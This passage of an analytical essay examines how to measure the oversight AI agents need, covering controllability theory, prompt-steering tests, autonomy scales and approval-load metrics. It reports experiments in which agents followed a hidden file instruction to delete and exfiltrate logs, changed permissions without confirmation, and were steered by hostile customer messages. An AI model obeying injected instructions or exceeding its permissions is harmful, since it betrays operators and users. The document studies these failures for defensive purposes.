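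With few drivers, this always failed because small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic grew too large. The success rate rose abruptly from almost zero to almost one when about a fifth of the nodes were drivers. More precise arithmetic would help only a little in large networks, because the difficulty grows exponentially as drivers are removed. The networks also took long detours to reach nearby targets. With 15 percent of the nodes as drivers, a network had to travel about 100,000 units through its possible states to reach a target a hundredth of a unit away.

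The threshold of a fifth depends on the networks, the precision of the arithmetic and how close to the target counts as success. Sun and Motter also calculated the whole input in advance, whereas Liu and Barabási note that engineers usually prefer feedback, which corrects errors as they appear. Even so, the simulations support the point in *Q* (2011), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, that controllability means that a control signal exists, not that it is one "you could ever hope to apply".

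A driver count can also be too high. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) show in *Target control of complex networks* that the method for full control overestimates how many drivers are needed to steer only a chosen set of nodes. For example, the shop doesn't have to control everything in its refund agent's memory if it can control the resulting payments and emails.

### Applying this to AI agents

The number of degrees of freedom is thus a poor guide to how many controls a supervisor needs, even in systems simple enough to solve exactly. The need also depends on how the parts affect one another and where the inputs and sensors are placed. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its refund agent with one shared set of instructions, and one copy has become too generous and the other too strict. A stricter instruction would improve the first and make the second worse. Giving each copy its own instructions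 would solve this without changing what either can do, so a count of their actions would not reflect the improvement.

More points of control help only if somebody can use them. *From Cancer Drivers to Cancer Keepers* (2025) makes this criticism of attempts to find driver nodes in the gene networks of tumours. The theory requires doctors to manipulate all the drivers together, but gene editing can't yet make dozens of coordinated changes in a living body. A clerk with 30 separate agents to adjust would have a milder version of the same problem.

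Controllability also isn't always good for the supervisor. Kalman's test doesn't depend on who controls the inputs, and customers' messages are inputs to the refund agent too. An agent that a dishonest customer can steer into any state is highly controllable, but the shop would need to watch it more closely.

The actual tests are hard to apply to AI agents because they require the system's equations, and nobody can write down the matrices A and B for the refund agent. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) recommends analysing language models as dynamical systems, but it lists their emergent behaviour and the difficulty of interpreting them among the unsolved problems. A map of which agent sends work to which is much easier to draw, but the dispute over driver nodes shows that such a map can be misleading on its own.

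The tests also assume linearity, meaning that doubling an input doubles its effect and that the effects of separate inputs add up. Verbal instructions don't work like this, since adding "not" can reverse what an agent does. Linear approximations can fail even for a car. Liu and Barabási describe one with four states (two for its position, one for its heading and one for the angle of its front wheels) and two inputs, steering and driving. Near a standstill with the wheels straight, the linear approximation fails Kalman's test because the car in the approximation can't turn or move sideways. Real drivers can still park in tight spaces by combining steering with short movements back and forth. A supervisor may likewise be able to steer an agent that fails a linear test.

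Much of what matters in software is yes-or-no facts, such as whether a refund has gone out. Mathematicians can convert a network of N such facts exactly into a linear system, but that system needs 2ᴺ states, which is more than a billion for thirty facts.

Finally, Kalman's test needs a fixed list of states. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an agent as a system that has a memory and a set of tools and observes only part of its environment. The refund agent's memory of a case grows with every message, and a new tool can give it more things to affect, so the number n in the test would keep changing. Researchers who study generative models have therefore begun to estimate controllability by sampling, which means trying many inputs and recording the model's outputs.

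## Measuring how far prompts can steer a generative model

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling method that works on any generative model without requiring its equations or access to its internals. The method is to send a model many prompts, measure one property of each reply, such as its length, and work out which values of that property a user can obtain.

The idea of treating prompts as control inputs is a few years older. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defined the set of outputs that some prompt can make a language model produce, and searched for prompts that led to particular outputs. Finding such a prompt proves that the output is reachable, but failing to find one proves little because the search may have missed a prompt that works. Cheng and colleagues instead sample prompts at random, which lets them attach a probability to the conclusion that an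 output is unreachable.

### Dialogue as a control process

A conversation starts from some opening text, x₀. At each turn the user sends a message, u, and the model returns a text or an image, x. In symbols,

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here t is the turn number, and φ is the model, which produces the next reply from the whole conversation so far. The readout, h, is a fixed rule for measuring that reply, and y is the measurement. For a user who wants to control length, h counts characters. For the refund agent, u could be a customer's message and y the number of dollars the agent pays.

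The reachable set contains every value of y that some sequence of t messages can produce from a given opening. Engineers' methods for estimating such sets in physical systems usually return a continuous range. But a language model builds its replies from a finite vocabulary, so measurements of those replies are separate points, possibly with wide gaps between them. If every reply scored either 0.1 or 0.9 for formality, a continuous range would wrongly include everything in between.

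Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the possible measurements into bins and check which bins the replies fall into. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. Measurements that are already categories, such as "even" and "odd", don't need to be divided.

### How many conversations to sample

Suppose there are N bins, and a bin counts as reachable if randomly chosen messages lead to it with probability at least p. One conversation misses such a bin with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the accepted risk of error, the number of conversations must satisfy

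m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

The formula includes N because each conversation can fill only one bin. With p and δ both at 0.05, it gives 104 conversations for ten bins and 149 for 100 bins.

The formula doesn't include the number of things the model could write. The number of possible 100-token emails from the refund agent has 470 digits, but if the shop sorts them into ten kinds, 104 conversations are enough. To check the formula, Cheng and colleagues scored 10,000 replies from one model to approximate the true reachable set, then ran their method 200 times. The method achieved the guaranteed 95 percent confidence, and about 40 conversations would have been enough in that test.

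The threshold p matters more than the number of bins, especially for safety. Suppose one customer message in a thousand persuades the refund agent to pay an unjustified $200. A sample of 104 messages would miss this about 90 percent of the time. Lowering p to 0.001 would cover such cases, but it raises the sample to 5,296 conversations. Even then, p depends on how the shop chooses its test messages. A dishonest customer chooses messages deliberately and may keep trying until one works, so a search like the one in *What's the Magic Word?* would be a better test of what that customer could do.

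### From one opening to many

A user who can get any level of formality after "Hello" may not be able to after a long argument about football. The controllable set contains the outcomes that are reachable from nearly every opening. Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling k openings, estimating a reachable set for each, and keeping only the bins that appear in all of them. The number of openings must satisfy

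k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where α is the share of openings that may fail to reach an outcome. The tolerated error in the final set is ε, which adds up the bins that don't belong there, each weighted by the share of openings that reach it. The accepted risk of exceeding that error is δ_C. If α is 0.1 and the other two are 0.05, k is 57. A bin that fewer than 90 percent of openings can reach then has less than a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in all 57 reachable sets.

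The calculation assumes that all 57 reachable sets are right. If each had a 5 percent risk of error, they would all be right only about 5 percent of the time. Each set therefore needs a much smaller δ, which requires more conversations. With ten bins and an overall risk of 5 percent, the total is about 12,400. That is practical for short texts but could take a lot of time for an agent that spends ten minutes on each task.

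Requiring a bin to appear in every reachable set is also stricter than the definition of the controllable set. An outcome that 95 percent of openings can reach should qualify when α is 0.1. But if the other 5 percent never lead to it, the outcome has only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 57 comparisons. A few such openings can therefore make a model look much less controllable than it is.

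*Controllable AI*, a November 2026 paper that shares an author with GenCtrl, describes a looser rule that keeps any outcome appearing for at least a fraction 1 − α of the sampled openings. This rule is closer to the definition, but it needs more openings than the paper samples, because the paper uses the same formula to set their number. With 57 openings, an outcome that only 85 percent of openings can reach would still pass about one time in eight.

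### Asking for a level of formality

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write a story with a given percentage of formality. The models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each. A separate program scored each story. If the score differed from the request, the model received an automatic message with both scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The conversations ran for five turns.

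Coverage is the share of possible outcomes in the controllable set. Without examples, none of the three models reached full coverage within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. *Controllable AI* reports that Gemma covered barely half the range. When the opening request also included five sample texts labelled with their formality, Qwen and Gemma reached 100 percent by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 didn't. One turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen and Gemma, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3.

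Even with full coverage, Qwen's stories had a median error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. In its conversations, it seemed to depend heavily on the examples, usually taking the sample text nearest to the target and changing a few words. Asked for 25.65 percent formality, it scored 12.27 on its first attempt and 25.24 on its second. Asked for 96.31 percent, it kept rewriting a sentence that began "Kindly proceed to the designated location" and never scored below 99.6, despite being told each time that the result was too formal.

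*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a few examples in the prompt gave most of the benefit for broad targets, but adding more could make narrowly specified targets harder to hit.

Cheng and colleagues gave the same three models other simple tasks, again with five examples and up to five turns. Their coverage varied widely:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
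| Formality from 0 to 100 percent | Incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| An even or an odd number | Incomplete | 100% | Incomplete |

Qwen was fully controllable for formality but almost uncontrollable for word length, where it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number as requested but failed after some openings, so its coverage was incomplete despite high average accuracy. This distinction is useful to a supervisor because an agent with a good average record can still fail consistently after certain kinds of message.

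### Reachable outcomes and requested outcomes

Coverage measures which outcomes a user can get from a model, but a model with high coverage may still not produce the outcome the user asks for. In one image task, Cheng and colleagues asked for pictures with a given percentage of colour saturation. Two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of saturations, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. A user who wanted a particular saturation would therefore have to generate many pictures and pick one.

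The models did better when asked for a particular number of objects. The prompts asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, using 80 kinds of object, and an automatic detector counted the objects in each image. FLUX-s did best, with a median correlation above 0.9 between the number requested and the number detected. Its median error was still 3.52 objects, though some of this could come from the detector. The models were worse at putting an object in a particular corner, and tended to put it in the centre.

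The shop would want its refund agent to have both coverage and accuracy. An agent that pays every amount from $1 to $200 at some point, regardless of its instructions, has full coverage, but the shop can't control how much it pays.

Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the chosen openings, inputs and readout. Their table of results supports this caution, since a model's coverage on one task did little to predict its coverage on the next. *Controllable AI* claims more strongly that such certificates hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution", and suggests that regulators could use them. The sampling formula doesn't support the claim of independence, because p is a probability under one particular distribution of prompts. A regulator would have to specify the prompts in the standard and check that real users send similar ones.

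### Larger models

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the formality task without examples. Coverage rose with size throughout this range. It also rose with size when they asked for a given text length or average word length. The match between requested and produced formality improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 that random formality levels would give. Giving the 4-billion model five examples and some feedback improved accuracy more than increasing model size to 14 billion did.

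This is evidence against assuming that a system with a larger range of behaviour needs more oversight. Cheng and colleagues expected larger models to be more controllable because they can express more. A model that can write in only one style can't follow a request for another, however much the user corrects it. In these tasks, a wider range gave the user more ways to get the right result.

Results from other research are less consistent, partly because the studies steer models in different ways. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations as it runs. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that this had less effect on larger models. But in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of concepts that could be steered rose from 5 of 23 in a model with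 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in one with 2.8 billion, and was no higher at 6.9 billion.

Prompts may benefit more from model size, because larger models tend to follow instructions better. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) suggests this is probably why combining prompts with activation steering worked better in larger Llama models, in a range from 1 to 8 billion parameters. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested how far prompts could shift models' answers about rights, and found that models of different sizes from the same family responded similarly. Writing a formal story on request and changing a position on government power are different kinds of compliance, and developers may well want more of the first and less of the second.

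All of these models are small. *Controllable AI* notes that modern models have up to a trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest Qwen model in the formality test. Nobody has shown that the trend continues at that size.

### What a supervisor would need to know

These tests measure whether a user can obtain a chosen output. A supervisor needs to know whether they would notice an unwanted action and could stop it in time, which high coverage doesn't show. As with Kalman's test, high coverage is bad if a dishonest customer controls the inputs.

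The shop could make the test more relevant by running it twice. The first run would vary the shop's own instructions, and high coverage would show that the agent can be set to follow different refund policies. The second would keep the policy fixed and vary the customers' messages. In that run, the shop would want few outcomes to be reachable beyond those the policy allows. Cheng and colleagues suggest something similar, estimating reachable sets under hostile inputs with just two bins, safe and unsafe. This would take only 72 conversations at the earlier settings, but the readout would have to classify replies as safe or unsafe, which for refunds means judging whether each complaint was justified.

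A third version could use the clerk's corrections as inputs and record whether the agent stops. That would test whether a correction works once sent, but not whether the clerk would spot the problem.

*Controllable AI* extends the framework to interventions made before a reply is finished. It treats a generative model as four nested processes: combining the tokens of a text, passing them through the model's layers, generating a reply step by step, and interacting with the outside world. GenCtrl's test covers only the interaction. At the level of the layers, a controller can read a feature such as sentiment from the model's internal activity and, if it is outside a permitted range, add the smallest correction that brings it back. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, this made the model's text less negative without making it less natural.

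Such a controller could reduce the number of corrections a supervisor has to make, if someone can identify the relevant feature inside the model. This is fairly easy for sentiment but may not be for a feature such as "this customer is lying". The paper recommends treating prompts as the last line of defence, because the inner processes have already finished by the time anyone can respond to the output. It discusses software agents and human oversight, but its example of a reachability test is GenCtrl's formality experiment.

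### Agents that use tools

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for an agent that uses tools. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) compares six recent ways of applying control theory to language-model agents, such as controlling which tool they choose or what information they receive, and lists none that estimates a controllable set. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, study agents with tools, but they use "controllability" to mean that people can observe, configure, reproduce and compare what an agent does.

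Some evidence suggests that control over a single reply doesn't carry over to a longer task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could improve an agent's decisions about when to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one activation-steering method scored slightly higher than prompting on the initial decision, at 42 percent compared with 40.5. A test of the first reply alone would therefore have favoured activation steering, even though it scored lower on the follow-up, at 16.25 percent compared with 24.5 for prompting.

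Baheri and Wei (2026) come closest to a supervisor's question in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They also use sampled data to estimate what is reachable, but they focus on irreversible harm. They put a filter between an agent and a small simulated file system. The filter tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmation for a change, and uses logs of earlier runs to calculate an upper limit on the probability that any permitted series of actions ends in harm. It forbids enough actions to keep that limit below a chosen level. If the logs don't show what an action does in a given situation, the filter assumes the worst outcome that could follow.

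Baheri and Wei ran three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model behind the same filter, with 150 runs for each. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and email them to an outsider. These are the results with each model's randomness turned off:

| Model size | Harmful runs without the filter | Harmful runs with the filter | Blocked proposals per 100 executed actions |
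| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 6.5 |

All three models had the same tools and permissions, so a count of their available actions would have been the same for each. Yet the smaller models needed more than six times as many interventions as the largest. The largest model mostly needed blocking when it followed the hidden instruction, while the smaller ones kept trying to change permissions before getting confirmation. The interventions were automatic and the task was a single simulation, so the figures don't show how much work a person would have had to do.

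The filter also raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent, because when the filter blocked it, the model often went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never succeeded, with or without the filter.

The guarantee covers any model that runs behind the filter, so a company could replace its model without repeating the calculation. But the guarantee depends on engineers choosing facts that capture everything relevant to harm. The filter in the file system could check whether the agent had confirmation before changing a file, but the refund agent's software has no record of whether a customer's mug really arrived broken.

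## Rating autonomy and counting human interventions

When run behind Baheri and Wei's filter, three models with the same tools and permissions needed very different numbers of interventions. It might therefore be better to base a measure of oversight on how far an agent works without people than on what it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing Dennett, note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that writers sometimes connect autonomy with an agent's "degrees of freedom", the range of actions open to it. They prefer to define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

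### Scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rate an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The refund agent could operate at any of their five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the clerk does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Handles each complaint, and asks the agent to look up an order or draft an email |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point |
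| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The agent has the same four tools and the same 222 possible actions at every level, so its agency stays constant as its autonomy rises. Adding a tool that runs code would greatly increase its agency, but its autonomy would stay at level 1 if the agent acted only when the clerk asked.

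A higher level of autonomy doesn't always mean a higher risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs its user's approval to do so. They argue that the two are about equally risky if a simple approval is all the second agent needs.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's levels of automated driving. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take over at any time, and at A.4 the system works alone in certain circumstances. These levels mix ability with permission, since an agent may be able to do every task alone and still have a clerk checking its work. *Defining AI Agents* gives this scale as an example of an autonomy evaluation that relies on capability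 benchmarks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give what the agent can affect a separate score, called efficacy. It combines the size of the agent's impact, for which they suggest empowerment as a possible measure, with the kind of environment it works in. An environment can be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning the agent reaches the outside world only through people. If a clerk has to approve each refund, the refund agent's environment is mediated, and with a limited impact its efficacy is E.2. If the agent pays customers directly, the nearest category is physical, which gives E.3. Removing the clerk raises both the efficacy and autonomy scores, although the agent's tools haven't changed.

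Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, object to rating a system's autonomy on a single scale. They point out that a level 3 car has a person ready to take over, while a level 3 ship on a maritime scale does not. A low level can also make a system look safe when something else, such as a fast-changing environment, makes the operator's job hard.

They therefore rate each system from 0 to 5 on eight axes and plot the scores on a radar chart. Six axes describe the system and its surroundings: how loosely its designers specified its behaviour, how well it adapts, how many kinds of task it performs, how complex those tasks are, and how varied and changeable its environment is. The other two are independence from intervention and independence from oversight. If the clerk only occasionally has to correct the refund agent and the shop audits the agent's work once a week, the agent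 scores 4 on both. If a new law required somebody to watch every case live, the agent's independence from oversight would fall to 0, but its independence from intervention would stay at 4.

### Why a supervision rating can't predict supervision

Suppose two shops run the same refund agent on the same kinds of complaint. One has a clerk approve every refund, which puts the agent at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The other lets it work alone at level 5 and spends far fewer hours on review. Across many such shops, higher autonomy would correlate strongly with fewer reviewing hours, but only because the scale's levels already reflect how much supervision the agent gets.

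Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher autonomy is possible only with less frequent or weaker direction or oversight. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, likewise scores autonomy by the level of human supervision. An agent that needs a person for every action gets the lowest rating, and one with no real-time oversight gets the highest. This is reasonable for estimating the risk that remains with the supervision in place, as it was in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. But a company can't use the score to decide how many reviewers to hire, because it has to decide how it will supervise the agent before it can score it.

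INSYTE's last two axes have the same problem. They also combine the oversight a system needs with the oversight it gets. Porter and colleagues define independence from oversight by how much the system is allowed to do without monitoring, but describe the levels by how much monitoring it "requires".

The other six axes don't depend on how closely anyone watches the system, so a researcher could rate a range of agents on them and test whether the ratings predict how much intervention each agent needs. Porter and colleagues' own evaluation mainly tested whether the framework was usable and useful, by having sixteen researchers and practitioners apply it to systems such as robotaxis and medical robots.

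### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

A manager can inspect an agent's code before launch. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. They read the orchestration code, which passes text to and from the language model and carries out its tool calls, without running it. They then rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

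| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | What to look for in the code | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | Whether code execution is off | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | Whether code runs in a sealed-off container | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions | Maximum number of rounds or automatic replies | 0.67 |
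| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | Setting for human input | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Logging and display functions | 0.47 |

The last column shows how well three researchers agreed when they rated ten applications, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement over all five attributes was 0.64. Eight of the applications received the higher rating for actions, and seven received it for never consulting the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who write such frameworks may strongly influence how much oversight agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode a default to run code outside the protective container.

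Raters agreed least on the actions an agent can take, the attribute closest to its degrees of freedom. Developers can add their own tools or connect other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do. The setting for human input can also mislead. In some AutoGen systems, the user talks to one agent, which directs several others that never ask for human input.

Code inspection only partly avoids the circularity. The ratings for actions and environment describe what the agent could affect, regardless of who is watching, but the setting for human input records a decision about supervision.

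### Counting requests for approval

The shop could also run the agent and count how often it needs a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures of this kind. Their concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A policy determines which tool calls the agent can make alone, and a person has to approve the rest. If v(τ) is the number of calls in a run τ that need approval, the human-in-the-loop load is

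HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over all runs that complete their task

The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / (total number of tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no human help. With no limit on k, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 complaints and resolves 90 correctly, 60 with a refund and an email and 30 with an email alone. If the clerk must approve every refund and every email, the load is 60 × 2 + 30 = 150. TCR@0 is zero, TCR@1 is 30 percent and TCR@2 is 90 percent. If the clerk must approve only refunds above $50, and 12 of the 60 are that large, the load falls to 12 and TCR@0 rises to 78 percent. The agent does the same work in both cases and mishandles the same ten complaints. Raising its refund ceiling wouldn't change the load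 or TCR@0 if it kept paying the same amounts.

Kolluri and colleagues' results show the same effect of the approval policy. They tested four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Three of the agents used information-flow control, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks what it influences. These agents can take a consequential action alone if no untrusted data influenced the decision. They can also send data without approval if every recipient has permission to read it. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

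| Agent | HITL load | Tasks completed without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic: needs approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic-IFC: needs approval only when an action fails the policy check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES: also hides untrusted text from the model that plans | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia: also tells that model what the policy is | About 17 | 59.1% |

Basic and Basic-IFC completed the same share of tasks overall. The change in the approval rule alone removed a third of the load.

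A fair comparison between agents therefore needs a fixed policy. FIDES and Prudentia operate under the same policy. With another model, o4-mini, they completed similar shares of the tasks (75.7 and 73.2 percent), but FIDES had a load of 36.8 and Prudentia 19.2. This difference in load comes from how the agents plan, so it isn't circular. Measuring it took repeated runs, though, and a different policy could change its size.

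The number of approvals also depends on what counts as one action. In a second benchmark, agents had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Basic needed approval for each click and each text entry, about three per task on GitLab. Prudentia needed none, because it could do these tasks without reading what other users had written.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse an untrusted text, after which the agent can act on it freely. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The number of interventions falls by 90 percent, but a careful person would still read all ten jobs before endorsing the email.

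In calculating the load, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every request in a successful run. They leave out failed runs because a user would probably notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. The load is therefore useful only alongside the completion rate, since an agent that completed nothing would have a load of zero even if somebody had to stop it a hundred times.

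It also covers only security. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can't catch a model that misunderstands its task or makes something up. It would also do little for the refund agent, because every complaint comes from an outsider, and any refund the agent decided on after reading one would need approval. The clerk could endorse the complaint instead, but a complaint about a broken mug can be false even if it contains no hidden instructions.

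### Counting the tasks an agent sets itself

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, look at who decides what the agent will do. Many agents break a goal down into a list of tasks. If the list has N tasks, of which the agent created N_I itself and consulted somebody about N_C, then

initiative rate = N_I / N

consultation rate = N_C / N

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

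The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and a company can choose them to suit its work.

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent one complaint, and the agent adds three tasks of its own and asks the clerk about one of the four. Its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.25, so with equal weights it scores 0.75. If it split the same work into nine tasks of its own instead of three, it would score 0.9, even though the clerk would still answer just one question. As with counts of actions, the score depends on how finely the work is divided, and in this case the agent decides that.

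Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to limit the cost of surplus stock and late orders. They used five prompts, resembling Feng and colleagues' five levels, to vary how much an agent involved its user. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were too noisy to show a clear effect.

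Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. The experiment doesn't support this, because its "user" was a simple function that approved every request. Consulting it gave the agent no new information and never stopped a bad order, so the retailer's higher costs can't have come from a loss of human judgement. The prompts may have changed how the agents ordered. The experiment does support their more general point that autonomy and performance are different. An agent with a low consultation rate may seldom need help, or it may not notice when it does.

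### Rating the hardest task an agent can finish

Another approach leaves supervision out of the definition and measures what an agent can do alone. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the most complex kind of task that an agent completes reliably:

autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

Here k is the complexity of a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and H is the success rate required. To find k, they group the clicks and commands recorded in an agent's run into meaningful steps and count the smallest of these steps. As a check, they had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels. It rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6 percent of cases.

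Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99 percent of complaints that take two steps, 96 percent of those that take four and 85 percent of those that take six. The agent's autonomy is 4 if the shop requires a 95 percent success rate and 6 if it requires 80 percent. The shop could use this rating to decide which complaints to send straight to a clerk. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which a person breaks a task too complex for the agent into simpler ones.

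The definition works best if success falls steadily as tasks become more complex. Wang and colleagues found that success fell sharply with complexity in software engineering, but agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks when the work involved finding information or dealing with others. An agent that failed on two-step tasks and passed on four-step tasks would still get a rating of 4. Complexity is also a poor measure of harm, since paying the wrong customer takes only one step.

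The best-known measure of this type is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and usually gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours. It wouldn't necessarily be able to run unattended for eight hours. It might finish the task in 20 minutes, or make a serious mistake in the first five. How long a system can safely go without attention is a separate quantity, which robotics researchers call neglect time.

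Wang and colleagues object that human completion time mixes a task's difficulty with the ability of the people who did it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest comparing tasks by the length of the plans people need for them, but to measure how complex an agent's goals are, which they rate separately from autonomy.

The success rate is a bigger problem for a supervisor. A model that succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks could still get one in 50 complaints wrong, even if each might take a clerk only five minutes to settle, and the shop can tolerate only one error in 1,000.

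Measures of task difficulty aren't circular, and a company can get them from trial runs before deployment. To use them to estimate how much oversight a system needs, the company would also have to know how much harm the system's failures do and how easily a reviewer can spot them.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to measuring oversight demand, though they intend it for assigning their five levels. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it gets level 5. Otherwise, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and becomes more involved each time until the agent reaches the threshold. The test therefore finds the least user involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold.

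This makes the rating depend on how much help the agent needs as well as on how its developers set it up. An agent that never asks for help might look like level 5 by design, but if it made too many mistakes, it would fail the first round and get a lower level. This partly conflicts with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from capability, but it makes the test more useful for planning oversight.

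The shop could adapt the test by setting a limit on wrong refunds instead of a required success rate. It would need a set of old complaints, say 1,000, with known right answers. Suppose the agent issues 20 wrong refunds when it works alone, 8 when a clerk must approve refunds above $50, and 3 when the clerk must approve every refund. A shop that tolerates 10 would choose the second arrangement, and the hours the clerk spent in that round would be an estimate of the oversight demand. Giving the agent more tools would affect the estimate only if it led to more mistakes or made them harder to catch.

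Rating an agent this way takes a lot of testing. Feng and colleagues note that establishing that an agent belongs at level 1 would take five rounds, and suggest starting from the level where the tester expects it to be. The result also depends on the standby user. A function that approves everything, like the one in the beer game, would catch no wrong refunds, and a clerk who knows this is a test may pay more attention than one reviewing the last case of a long day.

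The result would also stop being valid if the agent's setup changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could use such tests to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the shop gave its refund agent a tool that runs code, the shop would have to apply for a new certificate, even if the clerk kept approving the same refunds.

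## Predicting how many machines one person can supervise

Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation measures how much help a single agent needs. A company that runs many agents also has to know how many one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and have studied it for more than twenty years, so it has the longest experimental record of any measure of oversight demand.

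### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot's performance usually gets worse when a person stops paying attention to it, almost at once if the person was steering it and more slowly if it can find its own way. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time as how long performance takes to fall below a chosen threshold, and interaction time as how long the person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level.

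Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 60. While it runs alone, the person can attend to four other robots for 60 seconds each before having to return. With the original robot, that makes five. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the general formula in this way:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

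Each robot in the example takes up 60 of every 300 seconds, or a fifth of the person's attention, which also gives a fan-out of five.

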